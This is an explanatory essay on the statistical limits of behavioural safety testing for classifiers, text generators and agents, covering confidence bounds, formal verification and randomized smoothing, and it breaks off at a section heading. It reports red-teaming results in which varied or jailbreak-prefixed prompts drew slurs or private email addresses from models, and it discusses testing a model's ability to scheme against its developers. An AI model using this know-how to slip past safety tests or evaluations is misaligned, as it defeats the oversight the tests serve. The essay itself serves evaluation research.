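# Does the size of a model's output space change what behavioural safety testing can guarantee?

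## What a behavioural test can guarantee, and what an output space is

Behavioural safety testing means running an AI system on chosen inputs and judging its outputs without examining its internals. Software engineers had long used this method, called black-box testing, before *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to programs that process language. Developers now use such tests to help decide whether a model is fit for release, and they would like the results to guarantee something about how the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Researchers worked out many of the known guarantees for classifiers, which pick from a short list of labels, whereas language models write free text and some also take actions. It is disputed whether the guarantees still hold for language models, and whether the number of possible outputs is the reason they might not.

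An online shop's customer-support desk might use three AI systems. A classifier sends each incoming message to one of 10 queues, such as billing or returns. A generator writes the reply that the customer reads. An agent can send email and issue refunds on its own, then continue based on the responses it receives.

The input space of a system is the set of all inputs it can receive, and its output space is the set of all outputs it can produce. The router is a bounded classifier, a model that must return one label from a fixed, short list. Its output space has 10 members. The reply writer is an open-ended generator. The agent is also a generator, but the shop's software carries out its outputs as actions, which change its next inputs.

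A test also needs a judge, meaning the person, rule or model that marks an output as pass or fail. For the router, the judge can be a rule that compares its choice with the queue an experienced employee chose. For free text, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) allows three sorts of judge: a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier, or human moderators. Testers often combine them. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), which compares models' stated safety policies with their behaviour, runs every test item in a fresh conversation with the same sampling settings, then uses a keyword rule to look for phrases such as "I cannot". If a response contains refusal phrases and a lot of other content, a second language model judges the whole exchange, because some responses open with a refusal and then supply the forbidden information.

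The tester wants to end with an assurance claim, which states a safety property and the inputs, conditions and confidence for which it is said to hold. For the reply generator, the claim might be that, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than 1 reply in 1,000 promises a refund that shop policy forbids, on messages like last month's and with the current instructions and sampling settings. Published claims are often looser. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a statement about Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, made in the context of a benchmark for social bias, that the model abstains on questions it could answer but that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The researchers took a benchmark prompt that the model refused, generated variations of it, and obtained a response that listed slurs. They count this as a counterexample because the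 last clause of the statement is general. A developer could answer that the statement concerned only the bias benchmark, and the disagreement can't be settled because the statement doesn't specify which inputs it covers.

### How many outputs a generator has

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length cap. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

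With V possible tokens and L positions there are V^L sequences. Real vocabularies run from 32,000 tokens for Llama 2 to 201,088 for gpt-oss in the table that *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) gives, so 100,000 is a fair round number. For 32 positions the count is then

(10^5)^32 = 10^160.

Including replies that stop early adds only about one part in 100,000 to this count. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page equates a million tokens with roughly 555,000 words, so 32 tokens is about 18 words, the length of "Your refund of 40 euros is on its way and should reach your account within five working days." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for that model, gives a cap of 128,000 output tokens. With 100,000 tokens to choose from at each position, that allows 10^640,000 sequences, which is finite but too many to list. The count does not depend on model size.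 In the same vocabulary table, the smallest and largest OPT models differ more than a thousandfold in parameters but share one vocabulary of 50,272 tokens.

Nazeri and colleagues describe how a tester could calculate the exact chance of a failure on one prompt if it were possible to list every reply. The possible replies form a tree that branches V ways at each step. The tester would follow every branch to its end, have the judge mark each finished reply, and add up the probabilities of those that fail. For the router, this takes 10 steps, provided the tester can see the probability of each queue. The generator has too many possible replies to list, so the tester has to sample.

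The 10^160 figure overstates the variety a customer would meet. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is defined as B = exp(H/N), where H is the entropy of the whole output (a measure of how unpredictable it is) and N is its length. The output is then about as unpredictable as a random pick from B^N equally likely sequences. They found that alignment training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, lowers B by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and by as much as a factor of 10 at the start of an output, from 12 to 1.2. If B stayed the same for all 32 tokens of a reply, that drop would reduce the number of effective sequences from about 3 × 10^34 to about 340.

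That correction is large, but it is of limited help to a safety tester. Yang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens at every sampling step, and entropy gives little weight to rare outputs anyway. A forbidden promise that appears once in 100,000 replies would hardly change B. A few hundred may therefore be about right for what a generator usually writes, but a claim about everything it could write still has to cover all 10^160 sequences.

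The output space also depends on how the shop sets up the model. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra supports structured outputs, which restrict responses to a prescribed format. If the format allows only the ten queue names, the model becomes a bounded classifier, although its weights, its vocabulary and the customer messages stay the same.

### Four kinds of guarantee

The strictest guarantee is that no input in a stated region leads to a failure. At the desk, this could mean that no wording of a request to close an account ever lands in the sales queue. Testing alone can establish this only when the region is small enough to try every input and the system always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, someone has to analyse the model mathematically, which requires access to more than its behaviour. Kezins and Ekka (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, did this for guardrail classifiers,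 the filters that flag harmful text going into or out of a language model. They first had to define a region. Researchers working with images use all pictures within a small distance of a given one, but two texts a small distance apart need not have similar meanings. They built box-shaped regions, in which a solver can determine exactly whether a failure exists, and clusters of related meaning, which allow only a probabilistic answer. For all three toxicity classifiers they trained, every configuration of boxes contained a failure, although the classifiers scored well on ordinary metrics. Having only a short list of possible labels was therefore not enough to secure this guarantee.

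A weaker guarantee allows failures but limits how often they happen, which can be measured by two different probabilities. The failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution, such as next week's messages, leads to an output that fails. The elicitation probability, which Nazeri and colleagues bound, is the chance that one fixed prompt produces the unwanted behaviour when the model is sampled. Suppose a particular angry message produces a forbidden refund promise in 1 of 200 samples and makes up 1 in 10,000 messages. It adds only 1 in 2 million to the failure probability, but a customer who knows the wording and sends it 200 times will succeed about once on average. For either probability, a binomial calculation turns the test results into an upper confidence bound, a figure that exceeds the true probability with a stated confidence.

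Other guarantees apply to a set of answers. The router could return "billing or returns" when a message is unclear, with a guarantee that the sets it returns contain an acceptable queue 95 percent of the time. That percentage is called the answer coverage, and conformal prediction is the usual method for guaranteeing it. A set with one acceptable reply and nine dreadful ones still satisfies the guarantee, which limits its use for safety.

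Finally, a tester may claim that the test suite is adequate because it exercises enough of some list. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, asked testers to fill in a matrix whose rows are linguistic capabilities, such as handling negation, and whose columns are types of test. The share of such a list that a suite exercises is its test coverage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses this idea to identify a gap in Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to scheme, that is, to pursue aims covertly against its developers. DeepMind's own paper divides situational awareness, one of the abilities in question, into three components, and the reviewers object that the safety case never argues that the tests cover all three. Test coverage describes the tests and doesn't measure how often the system fails. Even a suite with full coverage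 can miss failures that its list omits.

### What else changes when the output space grows

Going from the router to the generator to the agent enlarges the output space and usually changes four other things with it.

| | Router | Reply generator | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | 10 queues | About 10^160 for 32 tokens | Text, emails and refunds, over many steps |
| Inputs | One message | The message, the conversation so far, shop policy | The same, plus the results of its own actions |
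| Random sampling | Usually none | Usually on | Usually on, and outside systems vary too |
| Correct answer | Usually one | Many acceptable replies | Many acceptable courses of action |
| Outputs alter later inputs | No | Only through the customer's next message | Yes, at every step |

Any of the four items in the table can cause a guarantee to fail, and the remedy depends on which one did. Each can also change while the output space stays the same.

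Generators tend to accept longer inputs than classifiers, and GPT-6 Astra accepts up to 922,000 tokens. But the router also takes free text, and a customer's 32-token message is one of 10^160 possible messages. Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which labelled text as positive, neutral or negative. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three failed more than 90 percent of the time. Changing a place name altered the Google model's classification in 20.8 percent of cases. These classifiers had only three possible outputs, so the difficulty came entirely from the inputs.

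If a system always gives the same output for the same input, one run settles that input. If its outputs vary, one run is weak evidence of what it will do next time. The temperature setting controls this variation. At 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. The report traces the variation to small numerical differences that depend on how many requests the server handles at once. After the engineers rewrote those computations, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix removed the variation without changing the size of the output space, so randomness and output size are separate properties.

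Customers cannot always set the temperature to 0. Those who use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud must set it to 1.0 or leave it unset, according to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5*. Even where 0 is allowed, it may not help much with agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that the share of tasks solved varied across ten identical runs of each configuration, even at temperature 0. In one configuration, it varied more at 0 than at 0.6.

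Whether a task has one correct answer is a separate matter from the size of the output space. Free text often has no single correct answer, since many strings reach the same outcome and nobody can sum their probabilities (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*). Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that human raters may disagree about what is harmful, and that there is a grey area between a clear refusal and an explicitly harmful reply. But a generator that has to copy out a 12-digit order number faces 10^12 possible numbers, only one of which is right. The router has 10 outputs, and a message that complains of a double charge and a broken kettle could properly go to either of two queues.

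**Feedback from actions.** An agent's actions can change what it sees at its next step. If it issues a refund in error, the account balance changes, and a customer may ask for another refund. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists tool use and the way behaviour compounds over long tasks among the features of agents that make behavioural evaluation insufficient. Feedback can occur even when the output space is small. An agent with three buttons (refund, escalate, close) has fewer outputs per step than the router, but over 20 steps it can press them in about 3.5 billion different sequences, and each press can change what it sees before the next.

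There are three competing views on how the size of the output space affects what behavioural tests can guarantee. The first is that size is irrelevant, because a judge reduces every output to pass or fail and the statistics use only that result. The second, close to the position of Schwinn and colleagues, is that open-ended outputs lack what guarantees for classifiers depended on, above all an agreed test of success and a usable measure of distance between outputs. The third is that behavioural tests cannot establish the strongest safety claims for any system, however few outputs it has. Seth and Sankarapu defend this view for claims such as the absence of hidden objectives.

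## The view that output size does not matter once every output is judged pass or fail

The argument for ignoring output size is that the judge gives every output one of only two marks, pass or fail. The shop's reply generator can write about 10^160 different replies of 32 tokens, but drawing a customer message at random and marking the model's reply is still equivalent to tossing a biased coin. The coin lands on "fail" with a fixed probability p, the failure probability, which is the total probability of all failing replies. The same holds for the router, with its own p. Nazeri and colleagues formalise this for a single prompt, using a judge that maps each output to 0 or 1 and assuming nothing about how the judge works inside. If the judge makes mistakes, the tests measure how often it marks "fail" rather than how often replies are bad, which is a serious but separate problem.

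A larger output space may well make failures more likely, since it offers more ways to go wrong. This doesn't weaken the argument, because the increase would show up in the failure probability p, which the tests measure.

### When every test passes

Suppose the shop runs n tests and all of them pass. One test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses an acceptable chance of error d, say 5 percent, and looks for the value of p at which a clean result would be exactly that unlikely:

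(1 − p)^n = d, which gives p = 1 − d^(1/n).

If the true failure probability were higher than 1 − d^(1/n), where n is the number of tests and d is a 5 percent chance of error, all n tests would pass less than 5 percent of the time. The tester can therefore report 1 − d^(1/n) as an upper bound with 95 percent confidence. Medical researchers use the same formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The formula depends only on the number of tests and the chance of error, not on the number of possible outputs or inputs.

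There is a shortcut for mental arithmetic. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so the 95 percent bound is about 3 divided by n. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6. The exact formula gives these sample sizes:

| Failure probability below | Clean tests, 95 percent confidence | Clean tests, 99 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
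| 1 percent | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The numbers are the same for the router and the reply generator, and also for the agent if the tester counts each whole run as one test. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the calculation to control policies, treating each complete episode as a single pass or fail.

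In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated plain English into SysML v2, a modelling language for engineers, and revised their drafts in response to a conformance check. All 604 cases ended without errors, so with 95 percent confidence the failure probability is below about 0.5 percent. The same bound would follow from 604 error-free decisions by a two-label classifier.

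AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a model that passes all of them has a 95 percent upper bound of 0.57 percent on its failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks whether such a result could support the most common claim in safety reports, that a developer has halved the rate of harm. A model that fails 0.1 percent of the time would pass all 520 prompts with probability 59 percent, and one that fails half as often would do so with probability 77 percent. Passing every prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is the safer of the two. It would be good evidence if the rate to be halved were 1 percent, and Kaur objects to critics who treat safety benchmarks as close to worthless.

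### When some tests fail

Real test runs usually turn up a few failures. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, worked out the general case and printed charts for reading off the limits. If x of the n tests fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have probability d:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = d,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. With x = 0 only the first term remains, and the equation reduces to the one above. A lower bound comes from the same reasoning applied to x or more failures. A tester who wants both ends of the interval has to split the chance of error between them, which makes each end a little looser. With no failures, a two-sided 95 percent interval needs 3,688 tests to get its upper end below 0.1 percent, against 2,995 for a one-sided bound.

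One failure in 2,995 tests raises the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent. To claim 0.1 percent despite that failure, the shop would have needed a plan for about 4,740 tests with at most one failure.

Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval exact because it contains the true proportion p at least as often as stated, for every p and every sample size n. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals, although they are wider. It adds that the binomial distribution is often a true description of the data, whereas most statistical models are approximations. This suits the pass-or-fail view, because once a judge has marked each reply, the number of failures in independent tests follows a binomial distribution. No further modelling is needed, even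 though nobody has a realistic model of how probability spreads over 10^160 replies.

### Where the number of outputs comes back in

All of this concerns one pass/fail rule, chosen before the tests. The sample sizes change when the tester wants more than that.

A shop has many rules for its replies. They should contain no forbidden refund promise, no insult, no other customer's address, and so on, perhaps up to 1,000 properties, each with its own judge reading the same replies. If the shop computes a separate 95 percent bound for every property, up to 50 of the 1,000 bounds could be wrong on average. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the chance of error among the claims, so each property gets 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The chance that at least one bound is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is again 5 percent, however the properties are related. Supporting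 a failure probability below 0.1 percent for each clean property then takes

ln(0.00005) / ln(0.999) ≈ 9,900 tests

where one property took 2,995. The cost grows with the logarithm of the number of properties, so a million properties would need only about 16,800.

The correction matters when only some properties come out clean and the shop wants to report on those. If all 1,000 come out clean, 2,995 tests are enough, because the shop can use a single combined judge that fails any reply breaking any rule. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) deals with a case where selection can't be avoided. The researchers generate a pool of candidate prompts for a language model that blocks malicious inputs, count how many attacks each candidate misses on the same examples, and choose among those that meet the target. They combine Clopper–Pearson bounds with the Bonferroni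 correction so that the chosen prompt's bound still holds. The guardrail has only two outputs, allow and block, so the need for extra tests comes from the number of claims and would arise with any output space.

A much stronger claim is to know the whole output distribution, meaning how likely every possible output is. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, collects the known costs. The usual measure of accuracy is total variation distance, the largest gap between estimated and true probability over all sets of outputs. With k possible outputs, accuracy ε and error chance δ, it is enough to draw

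n = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

samples, and no method can avoid growth in proportion to k. For the router's 10 queues, an accuracy of 1 percentage point and 95 percent confidence, that makes about 50,000 messages. For the 10^160 replies it makes about 3.5 × 10^163. Without a length cap the number of outputs is infinite, and *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) points out that no fixed sample size then works for every distribution. These are worst-case figures. Real models concentrate their probability on far fewer replies, so learning the common part of the distribution would be cheaper, but the tester doesn't know in advance how much cheaper.

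One of Canonne's proofs shows where the k comes from. Each set of outputs corresponds to a pass/fail rule that fails exactly the outputs in that set. With 10 queues there are 2^10 = 1,024 such rules, and the proof applies the Bonferroni argument to all of them at once. With k outputs there are 2^k rules, and the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k. Knowing the distribution therefore means knowing the failure rate under every possible judge, including judges devised after looking at the samples, while the binomial bound covers only one judge.

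A large output space makes it much more dangerous to choose the rule after seeing the outputs, but it does not affect a rule chosen independently of them. Suppose the shop stores 2,995 test replies, and someone then proposes the rule "fail any reply that is not, word for word, among these". None of the stored replies fails, so the formula would give a bound of 0.1 percent, but a generator that rarely repeats itself breaks this rule almost every time. The router would almost never break the equivalent rule, because 2,995 messages will have reached every queue that matters, leaving almost no probability for the others. If the shop decides next month to forbid any mention of a competitor's prices, it can run the new judge over the old replies and get a valid bound, provided nobody read the replies to decide on the rule.

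Developers often want something between these two claims. They have found some kinds of failure and have a plan for each, and they want to know how likely the next session is to bring a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) shows that this probability never rises as testing goes on and eventually approaches zero, as long as the outputs are countable, which token sequences always are. How quickly it falls depends on how many kinds of failure there are and how evenly they occur. Suppose 1 session in 100 fails. If all failures are of one kind, no new kind can appear after the first failure. If they are spread evenly over a million kinds, each kind has a chance of 1 in 100 million per session, and halving the probability of a new kind would take about 69 million sessions. There is therefore no fixed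 number of sessions, comparable to the earlier 2,995, that is enough for every system. The paper's method instead computes a bound on the probability from the failures as they arrive, and testing stops when the bound is low enough. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than the standard estimate, which dates from 1953.

### A certificate for language models

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) puts the pass/fail view into practice. It presents a programming language of the same name for writing tests of language models, including those that take images, and for turning the results into confidence intervals. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that these models' input spaces are so large that some failures are inevitable, and that mathematical analysis of a model's internals does not scale to modern systems. They therefore consider a statistical bound from black-box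 tests the strongest guarantee anyone can get for a real deployment.

A tester first describes the inputs as a graph. In a safety test over several turns of conversation, each node holds a question that might draw out dangerous information, and edges join questions with similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, then one of its neighbours, then an unused neighbour of that second question. The model answers all three in one conversation, which counts as a single trial and passes only if the judge marks every answer safe. The program repeats this n times, always from the same starting state and with fresh random numbers, and enters the number of passes into the Clopper–Pearson formula. Lumos requires that judges keep no memory between runs and do not change, so a language model acting as judge needs a new session for each run.

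Chaudhary and colleagues used the language to test two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on pictures from a driving simulator. The program chose the elements of a scene, such as a barrier ahead or an empty road, had the simulator draw it in clear weather or heavy rain, and asked a yes-or-no question whose right answer was determined by the scene. The models could respond with any text, and a string match decided whether the answer was right. Each test used 200 samples and gave a range for the model's accuracy at 95 percent confidence. Qwen2-VL's accuracy in answering that a right turn was possible was 78 to 88 percent in clear weather and 3 to 10 percent in rain. LLaVA's accuracy in answering whether the car had to stop was 19 to 30 percent in clear weather and 58 to 71 percent in rain.

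Two hundred samples are plenty to expose failures this common, but it is less clear what the failures mean. In one of the researchers' examples, Qwen2-VL advised against the turn because visibility was poor, which they describe as more cautious than necessary. LLaVA told a car facing a barrier that the road was clear. Each counts as one failure, although only the second would cause a crash. The study also makes many claims at once. Two models, three tasks and two kinds of weather give 12 intervals at 95 percent each, so the Bonferroni argument guarantees only 40 percent confidence that all 12 are right. Wider intervals would not make Qwen2-VL's result in the rain acceptable, but they would matter for closer comparisons.

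A second experiment tested whether models would give away private email addresses. The researchers took prompts from a collection of Enron emails and put randomly assembled jailbreak instructions in front of them. When they sampled one reply per prompt, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 94 to 99 percent for both Llama-3.2 (3B) and Qwen-3 (4B). They then used BEAVER, a program that bounds the probability of a leak over all possible replies to a prompt, on 50 prompts in each of ten versions of the test. For Qwen-3 the average interval fell to 52 to 76 percent, which means an average leak probability of at least 24 percent. The researchers explain that the sampled replies reflect only the model's default decoding settings, whereas BEAVER covers everything the model could generate. Both intervals are valid, but a developer who quotes one has to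 state the settings to which it applies.

### Assumptions that classifiers share

The binomial bound depends on assumptions that are easy to break. Testing the router requires all of them too, though they are sometimes presented as weaknesses specific to testing language models.

The tests must be independent draws. Suppose someone builds a suite of 3,000 messages by rewording each of 60 originals 50 times. If the system's success depends only on the original, not the wording, the suite contains 60 independent tests. A clean result then supports a failure probability below 4.9 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent tests would support. The same arithmetic applies to a router that mishandles one kind of complaint however the customer phrases it. With a generator, a tester can also make this mistake by sampling many replies to each message and counting each reply as a separate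 test. Those samples are independent evidence about the elicitation probability for that message, but estimating the failure probability over all messages requires a newly drawn message for each test.

The test inputs must also have the same distribution as the inputs in use. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, argues that an ordinary program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that testers cannot measure it in one environment and calculate it for another. If a system fails on every message about a product recall, and 1 in 5,000 test messages is about one, these messages contribute 0.02 percent to the failure probability, and 2,995 tests will probably include none of them. After a real recall, when 1 message in 50 is about it, the contribution is 2 percent, though neither the model nor its output space has changed. Lumos makes the assumption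 explicit by requiring the tester to write down the distribution, but customers' messages may not follow it. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between test and deployment inputs when the difference is known.

What is certified must also stay fixed. For a generator, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) includes the weights, the decoding procedure, the system prompt and the distribution of prompts. A change that alters the certified distribution requires a new calculation. Decoding settings can affect how often harmful replies appear. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one prompt, they saw no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Littlewood is equally strict about conventional software. After any repair, the cautious course is to treat the program as new and count only the clean tests since the repair, because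 the last fix may have introduced a worse fault. The same applies to a retrained router.

Finally, the simple formulas assume that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. A tester who recalculates the bound after every test and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong more than 5 percent of the time. Li and colleagues designed their bound to hold simultaneously after every test, so a developer can check it as often as they like. A developer testing a classifier faces the same temptation to stop early and could use the same kind of bound.

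Littlewood's own example, the computer that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station, has nearly the smallest output space possible because it only decides whether to shut the reactor down. To have 99 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the occasions that call for a shutdown, engineers need about 46,000 tests without a failure, the same number as for a system that writes essays. The station's engineers carried out a test of this kind.

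### Very low failure rates

The required number of tests is inversely proportional to the failure probability, so testing becomes impractical below some probability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) identified that threshold for aircraft and similar systems. They used the same coin model, with a constant chance of failure per input, and noted that a chance that varied over time would only make the problem harder.

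Safety standards for such software typically require a failure probability between 10^-7 and 10^-9 for a mission of 1 to 10 hours. At 10^-9 for a 10-hour mission, the average time to the first failure is about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. Extrapolating from past repairs does not help much. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the bugs earlier researchers had removed from one program and found that the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

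Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs slowly in service. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. It doesn't help with flight control software, which handles 10 or more inputs per second. The shop's reply generator is easier to test because its requirement is per reply and the shop can run many copies at once. But a claim of fewer than 1 failure in a billion replies would still take 3 billion tests without a failure. Kaur uses 100,000 independent prompts as an illustrative ceiling on what is feasible, and at 95 percent confidence, that many tests without a failure support a bound of about 3 in 100,000. A tighter bound requires ways of [bounding failures too rare to sample](#) or evidence other than test results.

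Butler and Finelli also remark that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. In practice, this makes the reply generator harder to test than the router, although the same formula applies to both. A rule can compare 3 million queue names with the correct ones in seconds. If a person needs one minute to check a reply against shop policy, 2,995 replies take about 50 hours and 3 million take 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work.

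## The view that unbounded outputs remove what classifier guarantees rested on

The coin model suits customers who aren't looking for failures, but it offers little protection against someone who searches for a message that makes the reply generator fail. If 1 message in 10 million triggers a forbidden refund promise, 2,995 random tests will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker needs to find it only once. A guarantee against attackers has to cover the worst input in some set, however rare. Researchers can give such guarantees for classifiers, within narrow limits. On the second view, those guarantees depended on things that disappear when a model writes free text.

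### Proving that a label cannot change

A classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Formal verification tries to prove that the correct label keeps the highest score for every input in a region, usually a small one around a known example. In the general definition, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out, the verifier receives a network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and has to show that no input in the set produces an unsafe output. For a classifier with K labels, this means showing that

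score(correct label) − score(other label) > 0

for every input in the region and each of the K − 1 other labels. A classifier with ten labels needs nine such proofs per region.

The verifier can't try the inputs one by one, because a region of slightly altered images contains far too many. Instead it encloses the region in a simple shape and calculates, layer by layer, a new shape that is certain to contain everything the network could compute from it. A common choice is the zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes as a centre point plus a set of directions, with limited movement along each. The last shape limits the scores. If the correct label's lead over a rival lies between 0.4 and 2.1, the rival can't score higher anywhere in the region. If the limits are −0.3 and 2.1, the result is inconclusive, because the shape is larger than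 the true set of outputs and the negative values may never occur. The verifier can then split the region in two and repeat the calculation on each half, where the shapes fit more tightly. It continues until it has proved every piece, found an input that gets the wrong label, or run out of time.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 writing the code.

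Most of these networks are small. One set of problems uses two image classifiers built as transformers, the type of network behind language models. The researchers who supplied the classifiers had to make them shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters, and the classifiers label only about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly. The smallest language models in common robustness benchmarks have more than 7 billion parameters, according to Schwinn and colleagues, so they are about 90,000 times larger. Researchers have begun to apply related methods to parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of attention, the operation that weighs earlier words against each other, in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, but this is still far from a proof about what a model writes.

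The size of the region strongly affects how much can be proved. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to be easy to verify on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One network, trained for changes of at most 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value, classifies 84 percent of unaltered test images correctly and is proved to classify 66 percent correctly under any such change. When the same design, with the same ten labels, is retrained for changes of up to 8 steps, those figures fall to 57 percent and 35 percent.

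Proofs are also possible for text classifiers, but they leave more uncovered. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to sort the sentence into one of two classes, such as whether or not a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers reworded each sentence many times and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifier has to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. The proof covers only the small network, and a rewording the researchers didn't include may fall outside the box.

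### Randomized smoothing

Another method avoids analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier around an existing one. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. If that label's probability under the noise is p, and p is more than one half, then no change to the image of size less than

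R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius R is 1.16. If p is only 0.6, the radius falls to 0.13. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A radius of 1.0 would let an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

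The proof rests on overlap. Altering the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies, but a small shift leaves most of the cloud where it was, so the share of copies with the top label can't fall far. It falls fastest if the original classifier happens to have a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, after a shift of length s the top label still has probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

which drops to one half exactly when s = σΦ⁻¹(p). Nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about the classifier than p, because a classifier with that straight boundary would change its answer just beyond it.

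The tester estimates p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to identify the top label and 100,000 more to compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its probability, with a 0.1 percent chance of error. Smoothing therefore provides a guarantee against an attacker from behavioural tests alone. But the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and the original may still be fragile. The number of samples also limits the radius, even for a perfectly robust classifier. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), which is the all-tests-pass formula in another form, and the radius is about 3.8σ.

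On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the 2019 method certified 49 percent of test images at radius 0.5 and 12 percent at radius 3. Each certificate took 110 seconds. Computing time is still a problem, and *RRISE* (2026) proposes replacing the thousands of noisy evaluations per image with a single pass through a second model that estimates the radius.

The formula for the radius doesn't include the number of labels. The procedure needs the model to give the same answer for more than half of the noisy copies, and an image classifier with 1,000 labels can meet this condition. The shop's reply generator would word its reply differently for almost every copy, so no single string would come close to half. But if a judge first reduces each output to one of two verdicts, the condition is easy to meet again.

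Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, did this for safety detectors, language models whose only task is to mark a prompt as harmful or safe. They replaced tokens at random instead of adding noise to pixels. On harmful requests from AdvBench, they could certify the verdict of a detector based on GPT-4o against changes to about 2 tokens on average. For a detector based on Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.4 tokens when the attacker could alter only a padded stretch at the end of the prompt. An attacker who can rewrite the whole prompt has far more freedom. The certified region also cannot grow much, because even 20 extra tokens can turn a dangerous request into a request to explain why something is dangerous, and the detector should then change its verdict.

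### Why language models might be different

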